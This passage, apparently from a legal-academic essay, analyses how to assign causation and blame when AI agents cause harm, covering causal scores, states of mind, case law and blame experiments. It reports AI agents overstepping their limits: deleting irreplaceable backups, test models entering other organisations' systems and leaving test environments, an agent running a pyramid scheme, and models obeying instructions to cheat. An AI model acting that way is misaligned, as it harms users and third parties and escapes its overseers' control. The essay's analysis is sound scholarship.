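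In the backup case, the user's arrow would probably be light for "free up space" and heavier for "delete the old backup". The weight of the developer's arrow would depend on documents that might come out only in a lawsuit, such as test reports showing that the agent deletes archives or a decision to drop a planned confirmation prompt. The method is useful for working out which evidence a claimant's lawyer should request.

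Mukherjee and Chang's framework is less useful as a measure of causation. They say in a note that it does not address factual causation, so courts still have to apply the but-for test first. The weights mostly reflect fault, because an arrow gets heavier when a party aimed at something unlawful, ignored a warning or skipped a safeguard. If a court treated a heavy arrow as proof of strong causation and then increased the same party's share for carelessness, it would count the same facts twice.

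The paper's two versions of the case pair a vague request with an innocent user and a precise request with a guilty one. It is harder to assign blame when a user knows that the agent copies illegally and makes the vague request anyway. Under the paper's criteria, the causal link between the request and the harm should count as strong, because the user foresaw the harm. A court that looked only at the wording would consider the link weak and reward the user for being vague.

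Mukherjee and Chang's proposal is also weak on foresight, because it would let courts infer what a developer should have known from the model's training data. A large language model's training data contains warnings about nearly everything, so a developer would be treated as foreseeing nearly everything. Lior's test has the same problem. The agent's logged warnings are much better evidence. If the log contains "this folder may hold the only backup" just before the delete command, the developer will struggle to explain why the harness let the command run.

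### The argument that tracing fails

Mukherjee and Chang (2026) are more pessimistic in another article, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, where they argue that it is often practically impossible to say which parts of a result came from the human and which from the machine. They describe the behaviour of modern agents as fluid because it is partly random, responds to the conversation so far, and adapts to the user's preferences without instructions to do so.

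In their example, a scholar has often asked an AI research assistant about comparative constitutional law, and on a later task the assistant adds foreign court decisions that nobody requested. The assistant may have acted on its own initiative or imitated the scholar's habits, and the scholar's next request will build on the addition. They think a log does not show which explanation is right, because it records inputs and outputs but not where an idea originated. This directly challenges Yao's method, which relies entirely on the log.

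Mukherjee and Chang would therefore give up on tracing when an agent causes harm. Companies that build or deploy agents in high-risk fields would be strictly liable, or would pay through a no-fault scheme, because they decide in advance how to design and use the system. Mukherjee and Chang worry that under present law, blame will otherwise fall on the nearest human, who may have had little real control, or a company will profit from an agent without paying for the harm.

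The argument is stronger for copyright and patents, which the article also covers, than for accidents. Deciding who wrote a passage may require knowing where the idea came from, but an expert can test whether a missing limit caused a deletion without knowing whose idea the deletion was. The expert can rerun the agent with and without the limit and compare how often it deletes the backup. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) criticises the wider tendency to treat AI as uniquely disruptive to causation, calling it "technological exceptionalism".

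Fluid agency is a more serious problem for agents that run for months and remember what their users tell them. If a user has approved fifty deletions in a row, the agent may have learned that this user likes deletions. For causation, those approvals are then part of the instruction, and rerunning the agent with only the last message would miss them. The expert has to rerun the agent with its memory restored, then compare the result with a run that has a different history. No outsider could do either for MJ Rathbun. In such cases the choice is between an adverse inference against whoever should have kept the records and the strict liability that Mukherjee and Chang recommend.

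### Scores for responsibility and blame

Even with perfect records, the but-for test only returns yes or no. Two computer scientists have defined a score that allows for degrees. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set a party's degree of responsibility at

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party's act. If the outcome already depends on the act, k is 0 and the score is 1. If the act was not a cause at all, the score is 0.

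Their standard example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result, so each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters would have to switch sides before any one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each supporter scores 1/6. Under the plain but-for test, none of the votes caused the 11–0 victory, which is clearly wrong. The score avoids this error by allowing for changes in the other votes.

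*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) explains the underlying models using a forest fire. Suppose lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If the wood is so wet that the fire needs both, removing either prevents the fire, and each gets a responsibility score of 1. If either is enough, the fire depends on the match only once the lightning is removed, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

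| Case | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fire that needs both lightning and a match | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Fire that either would start | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |
| Vote of 6–5 | 1 for each of 6 voters | 6 |
| Vote of 11–0 | 1/6 for each of 11 voters | 1.83 |

The scores are not shares of blame, because they can add up to more than 1. In the backup case, the deletion depended on the user's instruction, the firm's unlimited login and the developer's missing prompt (assuming the user would have heeded one). Each scores 1, for a total of 3. A court could divide each score by three, but that would only split blame equally among the causes someone thought to list. If the firm's lawyer added the colleague who never made a second copy, each share would fall from a third to a quarter, even though the events were the same.

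Scores also fall when several causes are each enough to cause the harm. If two employees tell two agents to clear the same folder, and both commands arrive at the same moment, each employee scores 1/2. With ten employees, each would score 1/10. The law is stricter, because section 27 of the Restatement counts each sufficient cause fully as a cause, however many others there are.

The method does help with the scheduled job that was going to empty archive-2025 at midnight anyway, where the but-for test suggests that the user caused nothing. Chockler and Halpern describe a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Suzy's throw is the only cause and scores 1/2, while Billy's scores 0. The user is in Suzy's position and so did cause the loss, though a court might award little for records that would have been deleted within hours.

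Suzy's score of 1/2 depends on the model excluding the possibility that Billy throws accurately but misses. If the model allows that possibility, the definition gives Suzy a score of 1. Halpern accepts that an act can be a cause in one model but not in a closely related one, and regards this as an advantage because it shifts the argument to which model better describes the world. It is also a risk for courts, because an event that the model leaves out cannot be a cause. A developer's expert who leaves a confirmation prompt out of the model therefore clears the developer before calculating anything.

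Degree of responsibility assumes that everyone knows the facts. Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is roughly the responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given what they knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Chockler and Halpern suggest that a court might consider what a person ought to have known instead of what they knew. An example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without learning that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure.

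Suppose the user thought there was a one-in-ten chance that a folder on the server held the firm's only backup, and knew that the agent would delete such a folder in a quarter of runs. The user's degree of blame is 1/10 × 1/4, or 0.025. If a label on the folder meant that the user should have known about the backup, the first probability becomes 1 and the blame rises to 0.25. The calculation uses only what was knowable beforehand, so the deletion itself does not increase the blame.

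Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the alternatives they could have chosen. A user who hoped the agent would destroy the backup and a user who would have been horrified by the idea both score 0.25 if they knew the same facts.

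## What each person knew and intended

To find someone at fault for a harm, a court has to establish that they caused it and also what they knew, should have known and wanted. Two people can type the same instruction and lose the same backup, yet deserve quite different treatment because they expected different results, which a court can't determine from the instruction alone.

The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), a template for US criminal statutes, grades the state of mind behind an act on four levels. Suppose four managers each type "free up space on the server" and lose the only copy of their customers' records.

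| What the manager had in mind | Level |
|---|---|
| Wants the records gone before a lawsuit, and has seen this agent clear out old archives | Purpose |
| Only wants the space, but is practically certain that the agent will delete the records | Knowledge |
| Realises that there is a serious risk and goes ahead anyway | Recklessness |
| Never thinks about backups, though a careful manager would have | Negligence |

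A fifth manager, whose IT supplier had assured her that the backups were on another machine, may not be at fault at all. Her instruction's vagueness is a fair excuse because nothing she knew gave her a reason to restrict the choice of files. The manager who feared a lawsuit lacks that excuse, having used the vagueness deliberately. Negligence is often enough for a compensation claim, but serious crimes usually require one of the higher levels of fault.

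An investigator can often use the interaction log and the surrounding circumstances to tell these managers apart. It counts against a manager if she normally names every folder but was vague this time, or if she had asked the agent a week earlier which files it tends to remove. What she did when she learned of the loss is also evidence.

### How definite an order has to be

Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is as guilty as if they had committed it themselves. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the sixteenth-century English case of Saunders and Archer. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she, not knowing it was poisoned, gave it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife had committed no crime. Archer, who had advised Saunders to poison his wife, was not liable for the child's death because he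 had agreed only to the killing of the wife.

An AI agent can easily be treated like the wife, since software cannot have a guilty mind. A user who tells an agent to wipe a competitor's server counts as the person who wiped it. But innocent agency makes someone further up the chain guilty only if that person already had the required intent. The wording of the order matters mainly as evidence of that intent, so the manager who wanted the records gone is as guilty as if she had named the folder.

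German law requires a more specific instruction when the person who carries it out knows what they are doing. Someone who intentionally induces another person to commit an intentional crime is an instigator and faces the same range of punishment as the offender. In a 1986 decision (BGHSt 34, 63), the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a man who had told an acquaintance in need of money that he would have to rob "a bank or a petrol station". The acquaintance then committed a robbery. The court held that naming two types of target was too indefinite for instigation. An instigator need not know every detail, but must have in mind enough of the main features of a particular crime for it to be recognisable as a single event. Some German scholars consider this too strict and would require only that the instigator grasped the kind and scale of the wrong.

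In *DPP for Northern Ireland v Maxwell* (1978), the House of Lords required less knowledge to convict a man who had helped with a crime. Maxwell guided a car to a pub, knowing that the men in the car planned an attack but not what weapons they would use. The Lords upheld his conviction because bombing was one of the crimes he had contemplated. By that reasoning, someone who knowingly helped a robber could be convicted without knowing whether the target was a bank or a petrol station.

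Neither rule applies directly to a user and an AI agent, because both assume a human offender. The German rule also depends partly on that offender's free choice. The man in the 1986 case left nearly everything to someone who could decide against the robbery and be punished for committing it. With an AI agent, no second person makes that choice or can be punished for it, so a user who wants a crime and leaves the details to software should benefit less from being vague. The German question is still useful for an honest user. Someone who typed "free up space" while thinking of temporary files did not have the destruction of customer records in mind in any recognisable form.

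When a user orders one crime and the agent commits a larger one of the same kind, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would hold the user responsible for the larger crime if the user foresaw it as possible. It relies on a 1985 Privy Council decision, *Chan Wing-Siu*, but the UK Supreme Court rejected that reasoning in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foreseeing a possible crime is now only evidence that an accomplice intended it. Just Security, an online law forum, also notes that inadvertence or mere negligence does not make someone an accomplice.

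### The user who prefers not to know

A user may leave the means unspecified so that they can later deny knowing about them. The doctrine of wilful blindness lets courts treat some people who avoided the truth as if they had known it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case, a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The US Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

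Suppose a manager strongly suspects that a folder holds the only copy of the records. The agent offers to list what it will delete, and she tells it not to show her. She probably meets both requirements. Someone who just writes a short instruction does not, since people write short instructions to save time. Switching off the log right before the job would be much more suspicious than turning off the confirmation prompts months earlier because they were annoying.

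The doctrine works less well for the agent's future choices. Before she types anything, the manager could check whether the folder holds the only backup. But the agent may not settle which folder it will delete until the run is under way, so before then the manager has nothing to avoid learning. If she writes "do whatever it takes, I don't need to know how", it is better to ask whether she was reckless, meaning that she consciously took a serious and unjustified risk.

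Once an agent is running, its operator can avoid learning what it has done. MJ Rathbun's operator did not read the blog post even after the agent reported negative feedback about it. This is closer to wilful blindness than anything known about the operator's conduct before publication, but a court would still need evidence that the operator strongly suspected what the post contained.

### The programmer's knowledge in *Quoine v B2C2*

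In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted when two computer programs made a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using an automated program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the exchange with hardly any offers. Quoine's software then bought ether for other customers from B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

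Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had been mistaken about the price. That defence depended partly on whether B2C2 knew of the mistake, but no human at B2C2 was watching when the trades went through. The court reasoned that the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, so it looked at what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the contracts were made. He had set the extreme price as a fallback for times when market data was missing. The majority found that when he set it, he neither knew that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept it nor intended to exploit such a buyer. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

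In *Quoine*, a person had chosen the price for a reason, and the court could examine that reason. When an AI agent chooses to delete a backup, no programmer has written that instruction, so a court cannot ask why somebody wrote it. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop for programs that could be said to have minds of their own. Randomness is only part of the difficulty. A program that rolls a die rarely surprises its author, but a language model can do something nobody foresaw even with its randomness switched off.

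We can still look for a human who knew something relevant, but with an agent that knowledge concerns a range of possible acts. Suppose a developer's tests show that its agent destroys the only copy of some data in one of every 200 cleaning jobs. If customers run a million such jobs, the developer can be practically certain that harm will occur and can expect about 5,000 losses, though it cannot predict which customers will be affected. A user who starts one job faces only a 0.5% risk and may never have heard of the tests.

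Criminal courts would hesitate to treat this as knowledge of any particular loss. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can predict that some workers will die, but nobody calls it a murderer for that reason alone. The figure is relevant in negligence because it indicates how much care the developer should have taken.

Another difference from *Quoine* is that Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent agreed to the Davos sponsorship, did not write the agent. B2C2's programmer was one of its directors, so the company answered for what he knew. It would be odd to treat Heyneman as knowing what the developer's engineers knew, though he can fairly answer for what he knew when he wrote his instruction and chose his settings.

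Lord Mance, who dissented in *Quoine*, would have asked whether a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would at once have recognised a fundamental mistake. This test may suit AI agents better, since no one has to reconstruct why the software did what it did. For the Davos deal, a court could ask whether a reasonable person who saw the terms and knew Heyneman's circumstances would have realised that he never meant to agree to them.

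### Intrusions that nobody ordered

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models they were testing had entered other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI's models entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's entered those of three organisations. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that Meta and Google later made similar disclosures. Nothing indicates that anyone at these companies told a model to enter another network.

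The CFAA, the federal anti-hacking statute, generally requires a knowing or intentional act. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), most commentators thought charges unlikely, partly because no human had decided to break in. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the department, told Johnson that he would not be looking at a CFAA charge under the present statute. Although the court in *Amazon v. Perplexity* ruled that an agent is a tool, prosecutors would still need a person or company with the required intent.

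In *AI Gone Rogue*, a law firm's note, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a way around this. They quote a clause of the statute that applies to someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. They argue that testing a model skilled at hacking with its safeguards deliberately reduced could be reckless. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional.

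Their two precedents do not settle the AI cases, because both defendants meant to reach the machines they affected, even if they did not intend the damage. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a student released a program he had written to spread to other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a carmaker sent a software update to its customers' cars. The AI companies say they meant their models to stay inside the tests, and Anthropic's models had even been told that they had no internet access.

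Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee." But the substitution adds a person who can have criminal intent, for which the company may have to answer. Software cannot have such intent.

Each new incident weakens the companies' position. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the company involved in the first one could say it did not know its agents could do this. He is right about knowledge of the danger, but knowing that an agent might do it again supports a finding of recklessness or negligence more readily than one of intent. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler also warns against treating the disclosures as one event, because they arose from different failures of control. All the incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards or permissive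 conditions, so they are weak evidence of what a developer should expect from an agent that tidies a customer's server.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology under California's computer crime law, which covers a defendant who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes the access. The group also cites AB 316, which bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. AB 316 does not remove the need to prove knowledge, so the group still has to show what OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the group's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

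California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, chose claims that depend less on intent. In November he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). He alleges that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable", and that OpenAI had "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had left the test environment. Those two verbs imply very different degrees of blame, because a company that ignored the signs knew about them and carried on, while one that missed them may only have been careless. The internal alerts and messages should show which it was.

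The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill proposed by U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, would amend the CFAA to set different standards for operators and developers. According to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking, so ignorance would not necessarily excuse a developer as it would an operator.

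### Crimes that no user intended

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* extends the problem to crimes that an agent hires people to help commit. In its main scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through freelance platforms to register a company and organise meetings. The user, who wanted only legal profits, returns weeks later and is shocked. The paper concludes that neither the user nor the developer would be criminally liable, because neither intended the crime. The freelancers would be liable only if they knew enough about the crime or had chosen not to know.

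The paper works through five scenarios with four parties each, and counts nine of the 20 outcomes as leaving a party without liability. This makes the gap in the law look larger than it is, because five of those nine outcomes are for the AI agent, which is a party in every scenario. Few people expect software to be prosecuted. The count also doesn't measure how often such crimes would occur.

The paper takes a cautious view of blaming users for negligence, because they often cannot foresee what an agent will do. The exception is a step that the task obviously involves. Someone who tells an agent to send an email can foresee that it will write and send one, and might be responsible if the email is defamatory. The paper predicts that users will become more exposed to liability as the dangers become common knowledge, since courts ask what an ordinary person would have foreseen. Telling an agent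 to "make me lots of money" might be innocent today but careless after a few well-publicised frauds.

It also proposes strict liability for users where a risk is common knowledge, by analogy with the UK's Animals Act 1971, under which the keeper of a dangerous animal can be liable without fault. Victims would then not have to prove that the user was careless. But the paper concedes that such a rule would probably still depend on what the user could foresee, and if a danger is common knowledge, a negligence claim may succeed anyway. The rule would make the most difference to users who knew the danger and took every sensible precaution, but whose agent caused harm anyway. It is hard to see why they should pay before a developer who could have made the agent safer for everyone.

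### The duty to ask before acting on a gap

A careful user knows, or can find out, that the records matter, that a lawsuit is coming or that a colleague moved the backup last night. The developer has no access to these facts, but a careful one should know from tests and customers' complaints how its agents tend to fail and which commands are irreversible.

The deletion becomes likely when nothing combines the developer's general knowledge with the user's knowledge of the particular case. A question such as "This folder may hold your only backup. Delete it permanently?" does this, because the developer can anticipate the need to ask and the user can supply the answer. That is the best argument for a duty to ask. The agent cannot owe the duty, so it has to fall on the developer, who decides whether the agent can recognise a gap and stop, and on the deployer, who can switch that feature off.

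The duty can't cover every gap, since an agent that asked about everything would save nobody any work. A formula from a US case about a runaway barge, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), helps to set the limit. Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. To allow for questions that users answer badly, P × L should also be multiplied by the chance that asking would prevent the harm.

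Suppose answering a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the folder has a 1% chance of holding the only copy, and losing it would cost $50,000. The expected loss is $500. Even if users approve 93% of such prompts without thinking, asking saves 7% of that, or $35, so the agent should ask. For a temporary cache with a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $100 problem, the expected loss is one cent, so the agent should proceed without asking. Real figures would be much less certain, but the gap between these two cases is wide enough that both conclusions would hold despite large errors.

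English law gives professionals some protection if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, but, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* notes, the practice must stand up to logical scrutiny. Even if competitors' agents also delete without asking, a developer would struggle to defend the practice, because asking a short question takes so little effort.

Asking for approval transfers blame to the user only if the question is informative, and "Proceed?" is not informative. A user who approved without reading has a much weaker complaint if the agent named the folder, warned that deletion was permanent and said it had found no other copy.

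Users also have a smaller duty. A manager who suspects that something on the server is irreplaceable can add one sentence asking the agent to list what it plans to delete. The people an agent hires may come to have a similar duty. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a freelancer would be negligent to accept a huge transfer of money at an agent's request without checking where it came from.

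## How people divide the blame in experiments

In many US trials, a jury decides what a defendant knew, whether the defendant caused the harm and how much of the fault was theirs. Jurors receive legal instructions, but they also bring their own ideas about blame, and judges use these ideas too. Parties who settle out of court are often guessing what a jury would do. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, start from the observation, which they trace to Hart and Honoré, that legal decisions on causation often rest on common sense. They ran five studies of how ordinary people judge a user and an AI system that both contributed to a harm, varying how much of the plan came from the user.

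### Who set the goal and who chose the means

Participants in the UK and the US read a short story online about Henry Brown, who uses a popular AI system. The system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, and the bank and its customers lose millions of dollars. Participants rated Brown and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each caused the losses, deserved blame and could have foreseen what happened. Brown's and the AI's ratings did not have to add up to 100. Participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Brown and without the AI.

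In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that it had decided by itself to hack the bank. On average they gave the AI 78.4 for blame and Brown 45.0. In the second study, three groups of just over 50 people read different versions:

| What Brown did | What the AI chose | Blame of Brown | Blame of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to make money by hacking the bank | Neither goal nor means | 86.7 | 47.4 |
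| Told the AI to generate money quickly | The means | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Only mentioned that he wanted funds for a political campaign | The goal and the means | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Brown's blame fell by 37 points when he left the means open, but no further when he left the goal open too. With groups of this size, there could still be a real difference of up to about 13 points either way between the last two rows. Even so, it is odd that a man who asked for nothing got half the maximum blame. The standard deviation was 35 points, so people disagreed a lot, with some thinking him nearly blameless and others very guilty.

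The 37-point drop can't be attributed to vagueness alone, because the stories also differ in how guilty Brown is. The Brown who specifies the means orders a bank robbery and is described as "malicious", while the Brown who leaves them open only wants money. To separate these effects, Carro and Lagnado would have needed a user who wants the crime but only hints at it, and another who specifies a lawful method that goes wrong. In the backup example, a user who types "delete the old backup" has no worse motives than one who types "free up space on the server", so the difference in blame might be much smaller.

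The story's wording may also have raised the AI's ratings, since it says the AI took the initiative and decided "autonomously". Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people are more likely to blame an AI if they perceive it as having a mind. A user's lawyer therefore has a reason to tell the jury what the agent "decided", and the claimant's lawyer has a reason to talk about commands and settings instead.

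Participants' estimates of what would have happened otherwise are also hard to reconcile with the but-for test. When Brown's request was vague, they rated the chance that the losses would have happened without him at 41 out of 100, and without the AI at 19, although they had read that his request triggered the hack. They may have reasoned that another user would soon have made the same request. That is sensible if the AI robs banks when asked for money, but a court would still treat Brown's request as a cause of this robbery.

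### The same words from a person and from an AI

In the third study, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking. Carro and Lagnado recruited 160 people for it and compared their ratings with those from the second study.

| Instruction | Who gave it | Who did the hacking | Blame of the one who gave it | Blame of the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hacking | Brown | The AI | 86.7 | 47.4 |
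| Names the hacking | The AI | Brown | 57.3 | 87.1 |
| "Generate money quickly" | Brown | The AI | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| "Generate money quickly" | The AI | Brown | 25.9 | 93.9 |

When the instruction named the crime, Brown got about 87 points of blame whether he gave the order or carried it out. When it left the crime open, most of the blame went to whoever chose the crime, though Brown got 20 points more than the AI for the same choice. He also got twice as much blame as the AI for making the vague request. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as free to refuse a bad instruction, but see an AI as more or less under the control of whoever instructs it. If so, people may excuse a user less for leaving the means to software than for leaving them to an employee. The study can't confirm this, because it didn't test a human instructing another human.

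*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such difference between humans and machines. In three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions, participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether it was a person or a machine. The results may differ because the human and the machine in these stories acted independently, so neither had told the other what to do.

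In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people punished selfish behaviour less when it followed selfish advice, and they punished it about equally whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Brown got less sympathy, perhaps because hacking a bank is too serious for advice to excuse.

### Adding the developer and splitting the AI

The fourth study added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in tests that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not done enough security testing, and Brown went grocery shopping while the AI ran. The fifth study left out the developer and divided the AI into a language model, which planned the hack, and an "agentic tool", which carried it out. Each study recruited 160 people.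 The table compares their blame ratings with those from the second study.

| Version | Brown | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 | n/a |
| Names the hacking, developer added | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| Names the hacking, AI split | 92.9 | Model 48.1, tool 49.7 | n/a |
| Vague request | 49.7 | 73.7 | n/a |
| Vague request, developer added | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| Vague request, AI split | 28.2 | Model 69.9, tool 79.3 | n/a |

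When Brown had made only a vague request, adding the developer to the story lowered his blame by 13 points. The AI's blame fell by five points, which could easily be chance. Brown's blame fell even though the new story gave people another reason to blame him, which was that he had left the AI unsupervised. When he had ordered the crime, adding the developer did not reduce his blame.

Participants blamed the developer about as much for failing to test the AI as for releasing one it knew to be dangerous. The law treats the first as negligence and the second as something closer to recklessness. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs, and a jury may care less than a lawyer would about whether OpenAI ignored them or missed them. But the story in which the developer knew of the danger also had a criminal user, who may have drawn some of the blame.

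The fifth study is more worrying for a court. Describing the AI as two components took 21 points off Brown's blame, although the people and events in the story were the same. A user's lawyer could produce this effect by describing the model, the harness, the memory and every tool to the jury. People also blamed the tool that made the transfers more than the model that planned them. If different companies had built the two, the harness company could be blamed more because its software ran the last command. Carro and Lagnado also report that the split lowered the AI's rating as a cause from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's rating alone. The two components averaged 73.5.

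These before-and-after comparisons are weaker evidence than the comparisons within each study. The people in the fourth and fifth studies were recruited separately from those in the second and were on average about eight years older, so they may have differed in other ways. The 13-point drop was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), while the 21-point drop was clearly significant. All five studies used the same story about a spectacular crime. Participants read a few paragraphs and judged the case alone, whereas jurors hear both sides and argue with one another.

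### Delegating to a person or a die

Economists were studying how people escape blame by delegating well before AI agents existed. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, which were worth money. The first player could choose an equal split of five points each, choose an unfair split that gave the first two players nine each and the other two one each, or let the second player decide. One of the two players who stood to lose could then pay a point to take up to seven points away from the others.

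First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost 4.27 points on average. If they delegated and the second player chose it, they lost only 1.31, and the second player lost 3.96. First players took advantage of this, and 56% delegated when punishment was possible, compared with 17% when it was not. In a ten-round version, delegation became more common over time, but the punishment for it did not increase.

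In another version, the first player could delegate only to a computerised die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time. The average punishment was 4.64 points for choosing the unfair split directly and 2.98 for leaving the choice to the die. Delegating to the die therefore removed about a third of the punishment, compared with about two-thirds for delegating to a person.

Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility based on how far each player's move raised the probability of the unfair result. If p is that probability before anyone moves, and q is the higher probability after the first player delegates, the first player's share of the responsibility is

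(q − p) / (1 − p)

and the second player has the rest. A die cannot be responsible for anything, so a first player who delegates to one keeps the whole share. This measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or bad intentions.

We can apply the formula to the backup example, using the same invented figures. The chance of deletion is 1/64 for routine maintenance and 1/4 after "free up space". The user's share is 15/63, or 24%, if the agent counts as a second player, and 100% if it counts as a die. Which share is right depends on whether software can bear responsibility, which the formula doesn't determine. The formula also leaves out the firm and the developer, whose earlier decisions helped to set both probabilities.

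Delegating can protect people from punishment even when the intermediary has no real choice. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, reports an experiment in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair outcomes. The person who delegated still got less punishment than one who chose directly, and the intermediary got more.

Delegating to an algorithm may protect people from blame better than delegating to another person. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, asked people to solve logic puzzles that affected another participant's pay. They could submit their own results or those of a substitute, either another person or an algorithm programmed to perform as well as the people in the room. After a bad result, people who had relied on the algorithm fared better than those who had relied on a person. After a good result, the type of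 substitute made no difference.

This seems to contradict the result with the die, but leaving a decision to a die looks like a way of avoiding it, whereas the algorithm was as good at the puzzles as a person. The first players in Zurich also stood to gain from the unfair split, while these participants gained nothing from a mistake. Most people who ask an agent to tidy a server are more like the puzzle solvers, but a user who hopes that incriminating records will disappear is more like the first players in Zurich.

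### What people request when they can be vague

Köbis and colleagues studied what people ask machines to do. In their two die-rolling experiments, with 597 and 801 participants, about 75% of people were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules, but only about 15% were honest when they set a dial between accuracy and profit.

The researchers explain this by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Someone who writes a rule to report a six after rolling a two has to put the lie into words, while someone who turns the dial towards profit does not. Few of the people who avoid being explicit would meet the legal test for wilful blindness, but their motive is much the same as that of people who do. Vagueness doesn't explain all of the dishonesty, since even explicit rules reduced honesty by 20 points compared with reporting in person, which the researchers had not expected.

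Being able to give vague instructions mattered more than whether the delegate was a machine. When participants wrote instructions for the die task in their own words, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people. In a second task, participants had to declare their earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a machine to declare slightly less of their income (82.9%) than a person (85.0%).

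Language models obeyed instructions to cheat much more often than people did. Across the two tasks, people complied with about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although they were paid for complying. The four language models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. They included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which developers have long since replaced, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The most effective safeguard was a specific ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's message. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective.

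A human assistant may refuse to do something dishonest, but a user who gives the job to software may lose that check. Köbis and colleagues therefore advise against interfaces that make it easy for users to claim they did not know how a machine would interpret their instructions. If a developer sells an agent with a dial like the one in the experiment and a user turns it to maximum profit, the developer should share the blame for the result.

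### Less blame and more wrongdoing

These experiments suggest that being vague can make people more willing to request something wrong and can also reduce the blame they get for it. But nobody has tested both effects on the same people. The participants who set the dial had a reason to cheat, while the Brown who made a vague request was innocent. We don't know how much a vague request would reduce the blame on a user known to have something to gain.

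People might be less forgiving than Brown's ratings suggest. Outside raters thought more of the typed die-task instructions asked for cheating than the writers admitted. Some raters probably read dishonesty into innocent messages, which is a risk for honest users who write short instructions.

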